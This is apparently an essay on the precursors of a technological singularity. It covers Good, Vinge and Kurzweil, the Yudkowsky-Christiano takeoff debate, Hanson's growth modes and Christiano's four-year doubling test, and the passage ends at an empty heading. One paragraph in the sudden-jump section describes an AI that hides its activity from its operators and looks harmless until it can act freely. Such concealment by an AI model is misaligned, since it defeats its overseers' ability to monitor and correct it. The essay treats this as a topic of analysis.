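# Events that might precede a technological singularity, and how to tell a gradual approach from a sudden one

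## What a technological singularity is, and what might announce it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technology to change faster than people can follow or predict. Most writers on the subject expect that intelligence to come from artificial intelligence (AI), though some have also considered enhanced human brains and computer networks. The idea has circulated among mathematicians and computer scientists since the 1950s. People use intelligence to design technology, so a technology that produced more intelligence could speed up its own improvement.

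Writers who expect a singularity disagree about what would happen first. Some expect almost no warning, while others expect years of economic upheaval. A precursor is an observable development that, on a given view, would come before a singularity. The choice of precursor matters in practice because a government that waits for an economic boom as its warning will get no warning if the boom comes last.

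### Three meanings of one word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and finds three main groups among them: an intelligence explosion, a limit to prediction, and accelerating change.

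The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who gave an early version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Good thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than it ever had. Good's guess for the date was 1978.

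*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the better-known version. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Writers today usually use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and "recursive self-improvement" for the loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more.

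If its premises hold, Good's argument establishes that the machine can design a better successor, but not that the successor will be much better, that it will arrive quickly, or that the next improvement will be as easy to find as the last. Good partly conceded this in 1962 when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. An editor of the same volume added in a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

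The idea of the singularity as a limit to prediction comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the term "technological singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated the arrival of minds greater than human ones as essential, because after that "our models must be discarded". Anyone who could say exactly where a champion chess program would move next could play as well as the program. By the same logic, nobody can work out in detail what a much greater intelligence would do. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that what lies beyond the singularity is as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

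This limit applies to the aftermath of a singularity, so people may still be able to spot one in advance. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), Vinge asked whether people had learned anything more about the world after a singularity and answered no. He thought the run-up, which includes any precursors, was a more tractable question.

Accelerating change is the version of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the claim is that technology grows exponentially while people expect it to grow in a straight line. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double is therefore constant, and a quantity that starts at N₀ and has a doubling time T reaches

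N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

after a time t. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads spreading over a lake. Suppose they double every three days and now cover 1/128 of the water, a little under 1 percent. After nine days they cover about 6 percent, after eighteen days half, and after twenty-one days all of it. An owner who looked at the nearly empty lake and left for a three-week holiday would come home to dead fish.

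The pads grew by the same 26 percent a day throughout. The end felt abrupt because the lake was large and its owner didn't measure the growth. Kurzweil writes of a "knee" in the curve, after which growth turns explosive, but an exponential curve has no fixed knee, because the bend moves when the vertical scale changes. Kurzweil does say that growth rates stay finite and that the apparent rupture exists only from the viewpoint of unenhanced humans. Some economic models, however, contain singular growth, which is faster than any exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil extrapolated exponential trends to arrive at 2045 for the singularity, the date given in the summary of his position on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of these debates took place.

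In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to blending the three meanings. He argued that they support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what Vinge says nobody can predict. That person also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take over the work, which Good's argument denies.

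The two views also imply different precursors. If Kurzweil is right, the approach is smooth, and people can date the singularity by extending the curve. But if Good is right, the precursor that matters is the threshold at which machines become good at designing machines, and a smooth trend before that threshold may be a poor guide to the pace afterward.

From here on, "singularity" means roughly what Vinge meant by it, a period of change too fast to follow or predict, caused by greater-than-human intelligence. "Intelligence explosion" is narrower and means a large acceleration of AI progress that AI systems cause by improving their successors. An intelligence explosion is one way a singularity could happen. Accelerating change is a claim about the path to a singularity, and it may be false even if a singularity happens.

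### Vinge's symptoms, and the surprise at the end

Vinge's 1993 essay contains an early list of precursors, which he called symptoms. He wrote most about automation, predicting that machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs and leave truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". Technological unemployment, which people had wrongly predicted many times before, would finally arrive. Another symptom was that ideas would spread faster. When Vinge began writing, a radical idea took decades to reach the general culture. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he admitted that the change might only reflect his own imagination fading with age. Science-fiction writers could already no longer picture a future far enough ahead to set a story in, and he expected other artists to have the same problem.

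Vinge's list has weaknesses as a set of warning signs. He attached no numbers to it, so nobody can say how much automation would count. The signs would also fit an ordinary, if painful, industrial transformation, in which machines took over skilled work for decades and no singularity followed.

Good and Vinge shared most of their premises but disagreed about when mass unemployment would occur. Good expected it to result from the intelligence explosion, because ultraintelligent machines would design cheap robots that would take people's jobs. Vinge expected it before the singularity.

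Despite the symptoms he listed, Vinge thought the event that set off the singularity would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. This is compatible with his list if the symptoms show that a singularity is getting closer but not when it will start. In a later talk (Vinge, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*), he likened the precursors of a very fast transition to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, where people can know that the danger exists without knowing when it will strike.

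In that talk, Vinge also split the singularity into two cases. In a "soft takeoff", the transition lasts years, and people may argue about when it began and ended. In a "hard takeoff", it lasts perhaps less than 100 hours and comes "without obvious precursors". So by 2005 Vinge no longer gave a single account of warning signs, because whether there would be any depended on the kind of takeoff.

Vinge returned to the subject in 2008 with an essay titled "Signs of the Singularity". Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reprints the passage on hard takeoff, in which a research group deliberately explores variations of its general theory until one experiment works and transforms the world in hours. Unlike in his 1993 account, the researchers are looking for what they find, and only the timing surprises them. Vinge gave two reasons to take such speed seriously.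 Malicious software such as the Slammer worm had already shown how fast code can spread, and early humans changed their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. Neither comes close to showing that a hard takeoff is likely. A worm copies itself without getting any smarter, and the rise of humans, though quick by the standards of evolution, took far longer than hours. According to Gizmodo's summary, Vinge says the singularity will "probably" happen this way, but in the passage itself he argues only that it could.

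By 2010 Vinge's emphasis had changed again. He had long compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, but he now thought that what was under way might be more like the Cambrian explosion, when, about half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex life forms appeared over millions of years. The comparison suggests that many kinds of new mind would arrive along several paths at once. Vinge thought humans could keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them. In 1993 he had said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2010 he stood by that.

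Vinge also described what the world should look like if he was wrong, which forecasters seldom do. In the 2007 talk, he said the signs that a singularity was not coming would begin with large software projects failing more and more spectacularly. Demand for better hardware would then dry up because nobody could use it, and chip makers would slow down even though no physical barrier stood in their way. These signs are more useful than the original symptoms in one respect, because we should expect to see different things depending on whether a singularity is coming.

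### Four things that "gradual" and "sudden" can mean

The transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence is usually called takeoff. People describe takeoffs as hard or soft, fast or slow, and continuous or discontinuous. These pairs mean different things, but people often use them interchangeably, and much of the argument over warning signs comes from this confusion.

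In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the length of the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Vinge's "soft" takeoff of a few years would be only moderate on this scale, so a stated duration is clearer than a label. In Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity*, a 2008 special report in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the idea of a technological big bang. Brooks expected machines to become more intelligent generation by generation, under the usual economic and social pressures, and concluded that the singularity would be a period and not an event.

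A capability jump is an advance far above the earlier trend, naturally measured in months or years of progress at the old pace. If a new system does what the trend predicted for five years later, that is a five-year jump. A takeoff can be short without containing any jump. Suppose AI systems do 1/128 of the world's research work, and their share doubles every month. Seven months later they do all of it. No month departs from the trend, and anyone with the monthly figures could have forecast the end date at the start. Annual statistics, however, might show under 1 percent one year and 100 percent the next. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, makes the same distinction between speed and continuity. It cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose "slow takeoff" is continuous but still becomes extremely fast.

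Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which a single entity or small group gains the new capability, from a global one that spreads through the whole economy. Which one occurs depends partly on what the feedback loop needs. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes one explosion that runs on better software alone, a second that also needs better chip technology, and a third that needs AI to improve chip production as well. A single company can have the researchers and computers needed to improve software, but chip production requires new factories, which take a long time to build. A software explosion could therefore happen while the rest of the economy looked much as before, whereas one that required new factories would be hard to miss.

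Finally, whether outsiders see a singularity coming depends on them as well as on the technology. Sandberg turns an argument of Yudkowsky's into a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence grows in a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. But people are poor judges of differences far below their own level, so a machine as clever as a mouse and one as clever as a chimpanzee both seem stupid to them. If *apparent* intelligence grows like e^(a+bt), machines seem to stand still for years and then shoot past humans. Sandberg warns against taking such models too literally, but this one shows that surprise is weak evidence of a jump. Secrecy can produce the same effect, because a company that makes steady progress for two years and publishes none of it will seem to everyone else to have advanced suddenly.

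With these meanings apart, it is easier to say what each camp expects. Vinge (2005), in *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, advised against betting on a single grand projection. He preferred to work out several credible scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each. Current expectations about AI fall into four such scenarios, which differ in what comes first:

- On the sudden-jump view, the decisive change comes quickly and with little prior effect on the world.
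- On the economy-first view, weaker AI will already have transformed the economy before the decisive systems arrive.
- On the research-first view, AI companies automate their own research, and AI progress speeds up, before most of the economy changes.
- On the diffusion view, AI spreads over decades, as earlier general technologies did, and no singular event follows.

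## The view that the change comes suddenly, with little warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the sudden-jump view. His bluntest account of the order of events he expects is in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, which records his response to an essay by Paul Christiano. Christiano had summed up fast takeoff as growth that accelerates from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent. Yudkowsky said this was not his view and that he expects growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", so no boom would appear in the statistics.

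Until the change, the economy looks fairly ordinary. AI companies have impressive products, but regulation and slow adoption limit the products' effect. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. Meanwhile, a research project sets out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. Its prototype, already well ahead of anything on sale, crosses a threshold of general ability, climbs far past the human level, and acts before any institution can respond. Yudkowsky calls this climb "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a 2008 passage in which he said it would take weeks or hours, not years or decades.

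The lack of warning is partly strategic. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. It would therefore look harmless until a small gain in ability let it hide everything and act freely, and its behaviour could then change abruptly.

AISafety.info points out that this view doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, though people often assume it does. According to the site, Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement by human researchers may produce big enough leaps first. Three of the main arguments for a sudden change would hold even if people did all the design work: the comparison between apes and humans, the possibility of a missing ingredient, and the existence of unused computing power. Only the argument about a project that improves itself requires AI to build better AI.

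### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky infers from human evolution that some small changes in a mind's design greatly widen the range of problems it can solve. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, and their lineages separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans build nuclear power plants. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains can also do metallurgy and nuclear physics. If AI developers made a similar change, two successive versions of a system might have enormously different effects despite having nearly the same code. The researcher Nate Soares has a related idea, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities quickly generalise to many new domains but its good behaviour does not.

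Christiano replied that evolution didn't select animals for usefulness. When a process optimises for one thing, other things can change abruptly because nothing pushes them along steadily. But AI developers try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) makes the same objection and adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing innovations. If that is true, a designer who aimed at human-like success could have built something with a chimp-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat worse. AI would then probably pass through a similar stage.

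Yudkowsky answered that evolution's aims don't change what evolution found. Adding a modest number of genes to an ape opened up many domains at once, so designs with this property must exist. He is right that they exist, but this doesn't tell us whether AI developers will reach one before less general systems have had years to change the economy. Yudkowsky allowed that gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern neural networks, leads a little more in that direction than evolution did. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he had called the fossil record only a light suggestion of a threshold. A few million years is long enough for many separate adaptations to add up.

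### A missing ingredient and unused computers

The same essay describes a machine "that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". On this argument, the systems just before the decisive one have nearly all of its parts but almost none of its effects. Yudkowsky later gave an example from outside AI, saying that as far as he knew, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Within AI, he cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which added only a little to earlier techniques but broke the trend in playing strength.

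The economist Robin Hanson has argued against this view since late 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated it in blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson thinks most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In a later passage that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson added that in sixty years of AI research, high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to how well systems performed.

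If Hanson is right, there is no final missing piece for a single project to find. This is probably his deepest disagreement with Yudkowsky. Hanson's list of factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest included "lumpy design", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky accepted the list, but they disagreed about whether intelligence is lumpy. Examples like Bitcoin can't settle that, because many other technologies improved bit by bit.

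A better algorithm would also have plenty of hardware to run on. In 2008 Yudkowsky noted that an ordinary processor ran at two billion cycles a second, twenty million times the rate of a neuron, which fires about a hundred times a second at best. He concluded that computers had advanced so far beyond AI theory that nobody knew how to use them for thinking, and that getting the theory right could cause a sudden jump. A successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas hominid brains took around five million years to grow fivefold.

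AI Impacts doubts that such a reserve would sit idle. If more hardware brought large, cheap gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time AI reached any given level. The exception is a new algorithm that suddenly makes the hardware much more useful. Unused computing power could therefore enlarge a leap that began with a missing ingredient, but it is hard to see how it could start one. The same is true of copying, because a company can run a new program on many machines at once, but that program usually replaces a slightly worse one already running on them.

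### Self-improvement within one project

Yudkowsky explains recursive self-improvement by comparing it to compound interest. If a bond pays a fixed amount m each year and its owner spends the money, total earnings after t years are

y = m × t

If the owner reinvests the earnings, growth depends on how much has already accumulated:

dy/dt = m × y, which gives y = e^(m×t) for a starting value of 1

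Human brains, which hardly change, have so far produced roughly exponential progress in technology. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if progress followed the same curve once computers that were themselves improving did the research. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall, when one improvement failed to lead to another, or to improve too quickly for people to follow. He thought a takeoff slow enough to follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

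A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast from slow. This seems correct, since with a small enough m the loop would take decades. Yudkowsky defended his view by arguing that human timescales cover a narrow range of the possible speeds, so an AI would probably fall outside it. But another commenter pointed out that humans do all the early work on an AI and keep supplying its parts for some time afterward, which ties at least the start of the process to human speeds.

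Yudkowsky's main example of a loop with a sharp threshold is the first nuclear reactor. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recounts how Enrico Fermi's team built it in a Chicago squash court in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Whether the reaction grew or died out depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Over 10,000 rounds, a reaction with a k of 0.9994 shrinks to about 1/400 of its starting size, while one with a k of 1.0006 grows about 400-fold. Fermi's pile passed k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers, and its first self-sustaining reaction had a k of 1.0006. Christiano had argued that AI will be only moderately good at improving itself before it becomes very good at it. Yudkowsky replied that this moderate stage might last a month, or even an hour.

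Fermi's pile shows that a steady build-up can have an abrupt result, but it fits the sudden-jump view less well than it seems to. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer would make the pile critical. Once the pile was critical, the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for him to let it run for 28 minutes and then shut it down. He could predict the threshold because he had a good theory. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, as Yudkowsky effectively admitted when he wrote that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively.

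Hanson replied by looking for a project that had already tried something similar. He imagined a company called UberTool, which would keep its inventions to itself and use each generation of tools to build the next until it could take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's project. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team developed the mouse and working hypertext, and showed them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. The tools greatly influenced computing, but they didn't make their inventors radically more productive, even at improving tools.

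Yudkowsky thought that whether a competitor takes over depends on how quickly its output becomes an input to its own further improvement. In his view, this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. An AI that rewrites itself has a much faster feedback loop than a team of people with better screens. But Engelbart's failure shows that a promising loop can still fail, and Hanson could point to other forces against a lone winner. Competitors copy one another, share standards and buy from one another. Hanson thought these forces had made farming and industry spread far more evenly than the first form of life, which seems to have eliminated all its rivals.

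AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion about self-improvement. It argues that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast and far enough to dominate the world, so expecting this one to do so requires a special reason. It says quantitative models could provide one if they showed very fast growth.

### Grace's list

The AI Impacts page began as a collection by the researcher Katja Grace. It covers eleven reasons to expect a discontinuity, including the ones above. For each reason, it gives the counterarguments and usually the evidence that would make the reason convincing. Several of the other reasons concern thresholds. AI that improves gradually may suddenly be able to outcompete people, just as a boat that improves gradually may suddenly be able to reach the next island.

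AI Impacts answers the boat example with one about guns. Suppose a gun that fires at 500 metres per second is a hundred times more useful than a slightly slower one. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build it. Bullet speed jumps, but value for money doesn't, because the better gun costs so much more. There is also no single level of human skill for machines to pass, because skill varies widely from person to person and from task to task. But the gun argument works only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance, and nobody recognises Yudkowsky's missing ingredient until it works.

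Another reason given for expecting a sudden change is that AI has uneven skills. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to replace drivers, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so their arrival could sharply improve bicycle safety. The counterargument is that machines usually assist people before they replace them. For example, drivers already navigate about as well as computers do, because they use computers to navigate.

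AI Impacts found none of the eleven arguments convincing enough to raise its estimate for AI above the low rate at which technologies make large jumps, but it left the question open. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) gave a reason to doubt her own conclusion. Many people who had thought about the subject gave a local takeoff a substantial probability, so she was "probably missing things".

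### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017) also argues, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people won't agree that AGI is close until it is too late. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill out a questionnaire in a room, then let in smoke. Five of the eight groups didn't react or report the smoke, even when they began to cough. A student alone responded 75 percent of the time, but a student beside two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time.

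Yudkowsky thinks that AI will produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm. Fire alarms are usually false, so they are weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. But an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. An AI achievement won't have this effect, he thinks, because its significance will be open to argument. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo more seriously, but anyone could argue that Go had also been easier to automate than expected.

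He doubts that experts will do much better. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Ernest Rutherford called energy from splitting atoms "moonshine" in 1933. In 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Experts tend to judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard the work feels with their current tools, and it feels hard until shortly before it succeeds. Everyone outside the leading project knows even less about how close it is.

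Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He also cites a survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2017, in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, and a 50% chance that every *occupation* would be fully automated within 121 years. A commenter suggested that the group asked about occupations gave a later date because they had first answered questions about individual occupations. Either way, a 77-year gap between the answers to such similar questions makes it hard to put much weight on either one.

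These examples are better evidence that the timing is uncertain than that the change is near. All of them are technologies that did arrive soon, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He argues that a distant technology and a close one feel the same to people at the time. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump, since people could disagree about what even a slow approach means. It also doesn't show that an alarm is impossible to build. Another commenter noted that people react to fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them to. Governments could choose a trigger in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and practise responding to it.

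### What would count against the view, and the 2021 bet

The sudden-jump view predicts little that is distinctive for most of the time before the event. The economy would stay near its trend, there would be surprising advances on particular tasks, and experts would disagree. The diffusion view also predicts an economy near its trend, so observing one doesn't help decide between the two views.

But the view makes some outcomes unlikely. Yudkowsky has named several that he thought fitted Christiano's expectations better than his own. One is the world economy doubling within any four-year period before the end, which would take growth of about 19 percent a year. Another is somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Several years in which AI was useful but mediocre at improving AI would also count against his view, since he expects that stage to be very short.

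These tests might come too late to be much use, so in 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction they could test sooner. Christiano expects a slower takeoff, in which weaker AI transforms the economy first. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. The stake was credibility. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit", a factor of two, because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because 92 percent is not much more than 84 percent.

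Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to the announcement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the result.

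Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He had also explained why the bet was a weak test of the larger dispute. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there is weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, well-funded fields. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved by then. The gold medal was a surprise for someone who gave it an 8 percent chance, but it didn't require a new level of ability.

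## The view that the economy transforms first

The standard statement of the economy-first view is a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree mainly about the years before anyone builds a decisive AI system. Yudkowsky expects the world to be fairly normal during those years, while Christiano expects it to be in upheaval by the time the most dangerous systems arrive.

### Why a worse version should come first

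Christiano observes that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so people will probably have a slightly worse AI before they have an incredibly capable one. He adds that the slightly worse AI would affect growth and military power almost as much. Before AI can make the world economy grow by 100 percent a year, less capable AI should make it grow by, say, 50 percent. He thinks the gap is likely to be years, not months or decades.

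The claim about impact depends on how businesses adopt technology. A company will use a mediocre AI system if the work it does is worth more than it costs to run. Many companies look for such uses, so by the time a better system is ready, the mediocre one will already be in use wherever it is profitable. The better system then replaces it in an economy that AI has already changed. This also limits what a project can gain from a small lead. Christiano thinks that even an AI well short of AGI could have given its owner decisive power over the world of 2018, but by the time anyone builds it, rivals should have something nearly as good.

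Christiano answers most arguments for a sudden change by saying that a weaker version will come first. If AGI will be very quick to put to work, a cruder AGI will be fairly quick. If training a much larger model produces a leap, somebody will have trained a medium-sized one first. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern, and he says that equally good reasons to expect a jump in AI would largely persuade him.

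Yudkowsky's argument about a missing ingredient implies that a slightly worse system may have almost no effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he notes that there was an almost critical nuclear pile an hour before Fermi's went critical, but it produced no useful power. He adds that the Wright brothers' prototypes weren't just versions of their successful aircraft that flew 80 percent slower. To answer him, Christiano needs evidence that AI's usefulness rises smoothly with its quality.

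Christiano has looked for that evidence in revenue. Suppose someone who expects a sudden jump thinks that general AI systems will be earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year when it happens, and spreads their probability evenly over the six tenfold steps in that range. Christiano guessed that revenue in 2023 would be about $1 billion, which is two steps up. The person gave revenue only a two-thirds chance of getting that far before the jump, so the odds should shift by a factor of 3/2 toward the economy-first view. At $100 billion, four steps up, the factor would be three.

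A critic replied that Christiano had attributed a prediction to people who hadn't made it. The critic's theory concerned AGI and implied nothing about the earnings of lesser software. Christiano answered that a sudden jump does require earlier systems to have had limited effects. He is right about that, but revenue is weak evidence while it is small. Almost anyone could have foreseen a billion-dollar AI industry, since translation alone is worth many times more. The two views make clearly different predictions only when revenue reaches the trillions.

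### The four-year test

To make the dispute precise, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. "Slow" is relative, since at 3 percent annual growth the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Christiano has described the takeoff he expects as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

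One objection is that AI could improve gradually for years and still barely show up in world output until the end. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is just the sum of human output H and AI output A:

Y = H + A

Suppose human output stays constant and AI output grows by a factor g every year. The first one-year doubling starts when

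H + gA = 2(H + A), which gives A = H / (g − 2)

If AI output triples every year, g is 3 and the doubling starts when AI produces as much as humans do. If it grows tenfold, the doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much. With human output set at 100, the years around that moment look like this:

| Year | AI output (tripling) | Total | AI output (tenfold) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
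| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.001 | 100.0 |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 0.01 | 100.0 |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 1.3 | 101.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| +1 | 300 | 400 | 125 | 225 |

In the tripling case, output grows from 101.2 to 200 in the four years before the one-year doubling starts, a factor of 1.98, just short of the required 2. If human output also grows by 3 percent a year, the factor rises to about 2.2 and the takeoff counts as slow. In the tenfold case, output grows by only 12.5 percent over the four years, or about 26 percent with the same human growth, so the takeoff clearly fails the test. With human growth at 3 percent, a takeoff counts as slow if AI growth is below about 3.2-fold a year.

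Christiano thought that the output of general AI was growing somewhat faster than threefold, but he expected other factors to slow the takeoff, mainly that people and AI are not perfect substitutes. When a person supplies what an AI lacks, the two produce more together than they would separately, so AI adds to growth earlier than the model implies. Christiano gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that AI's weakness at long tasks would be enough by itself to make the takeoff unambiguously slow. The person he was answering thought this effect was negligible, but agreed that a slow takeoff was likely if it wasn't.

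By then Christiano had raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as the test defines it, from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Nearly all of that probability was for cases close to the test's cutoff. He gave the kind of abrupt leap Yudkowsky describes less than a 10 percent chance, so a failed test wouldn't necessarily mean that Yudkowsky was right.

Even a takeoff that passes may come with little warning. In the tripling case, total output grows by about 2, 7, 20, 50 and then 100 percent in successive years. An economist could mistake the 7 percent year for a recovery from a recession, which leaves about two years of unmistakable warning. In the tenfold case, yearly growth goes from 1 percent to 11 percent to 100 percent. But anyone who tracked AI output separately could see the change coming much earlier.

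### Earlier accelerations

The economy-first view draws on an older tradition that treats AI as one more economic revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* starts its history of the dispute with Hanson, who in 2008 expected AI to arrive much as farming and industry had.

Hanson divides economic history into growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly steady pace. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers, and every fifteen years in the industrial economy. Farming shortened the doubling time about 250-fold, and industry almost 70-fold. Another change on this scale would cut it from fifteen years to between three weeks and three months.

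These figures make explosive growth more plausible, but they don't show that a slower boom would come first. Christiano's test requires the economy to pass through intermediate speeds on its way from one growth mode to the next. An AI sector that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. If it started small inside an ordinary economy, it would fail the test by much more than the tenfold case does.

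AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked at whether it had done so in the past. Using historical estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year, AI Impacts searched for times when output doubled in n years without having already doubled in 4n years or less. It found two apparent exceptions:

- Between 4,000 and 3,000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
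- Between 10,000 and 4,000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. The records are sparse, but at the pace just before this period a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

The late Middle Ages were almost a third case. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. It had, however, doubled in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. AI Impacts treats this as a different kind of case because output fell between 1100 and 1300.

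The pattern holds for the last 5,000 years, even through the Industrial Revolution. But the earlier exception coincides with the start of farming, one of the two changes of mode in Hanson's series from foragers to industry, so only one of the two fits the pattern. The evidence is also shaky, since nobody measured output in 4,000 BC, and AI Impacts added a note in May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the check was temporarily wrong.

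### Broad automation before research

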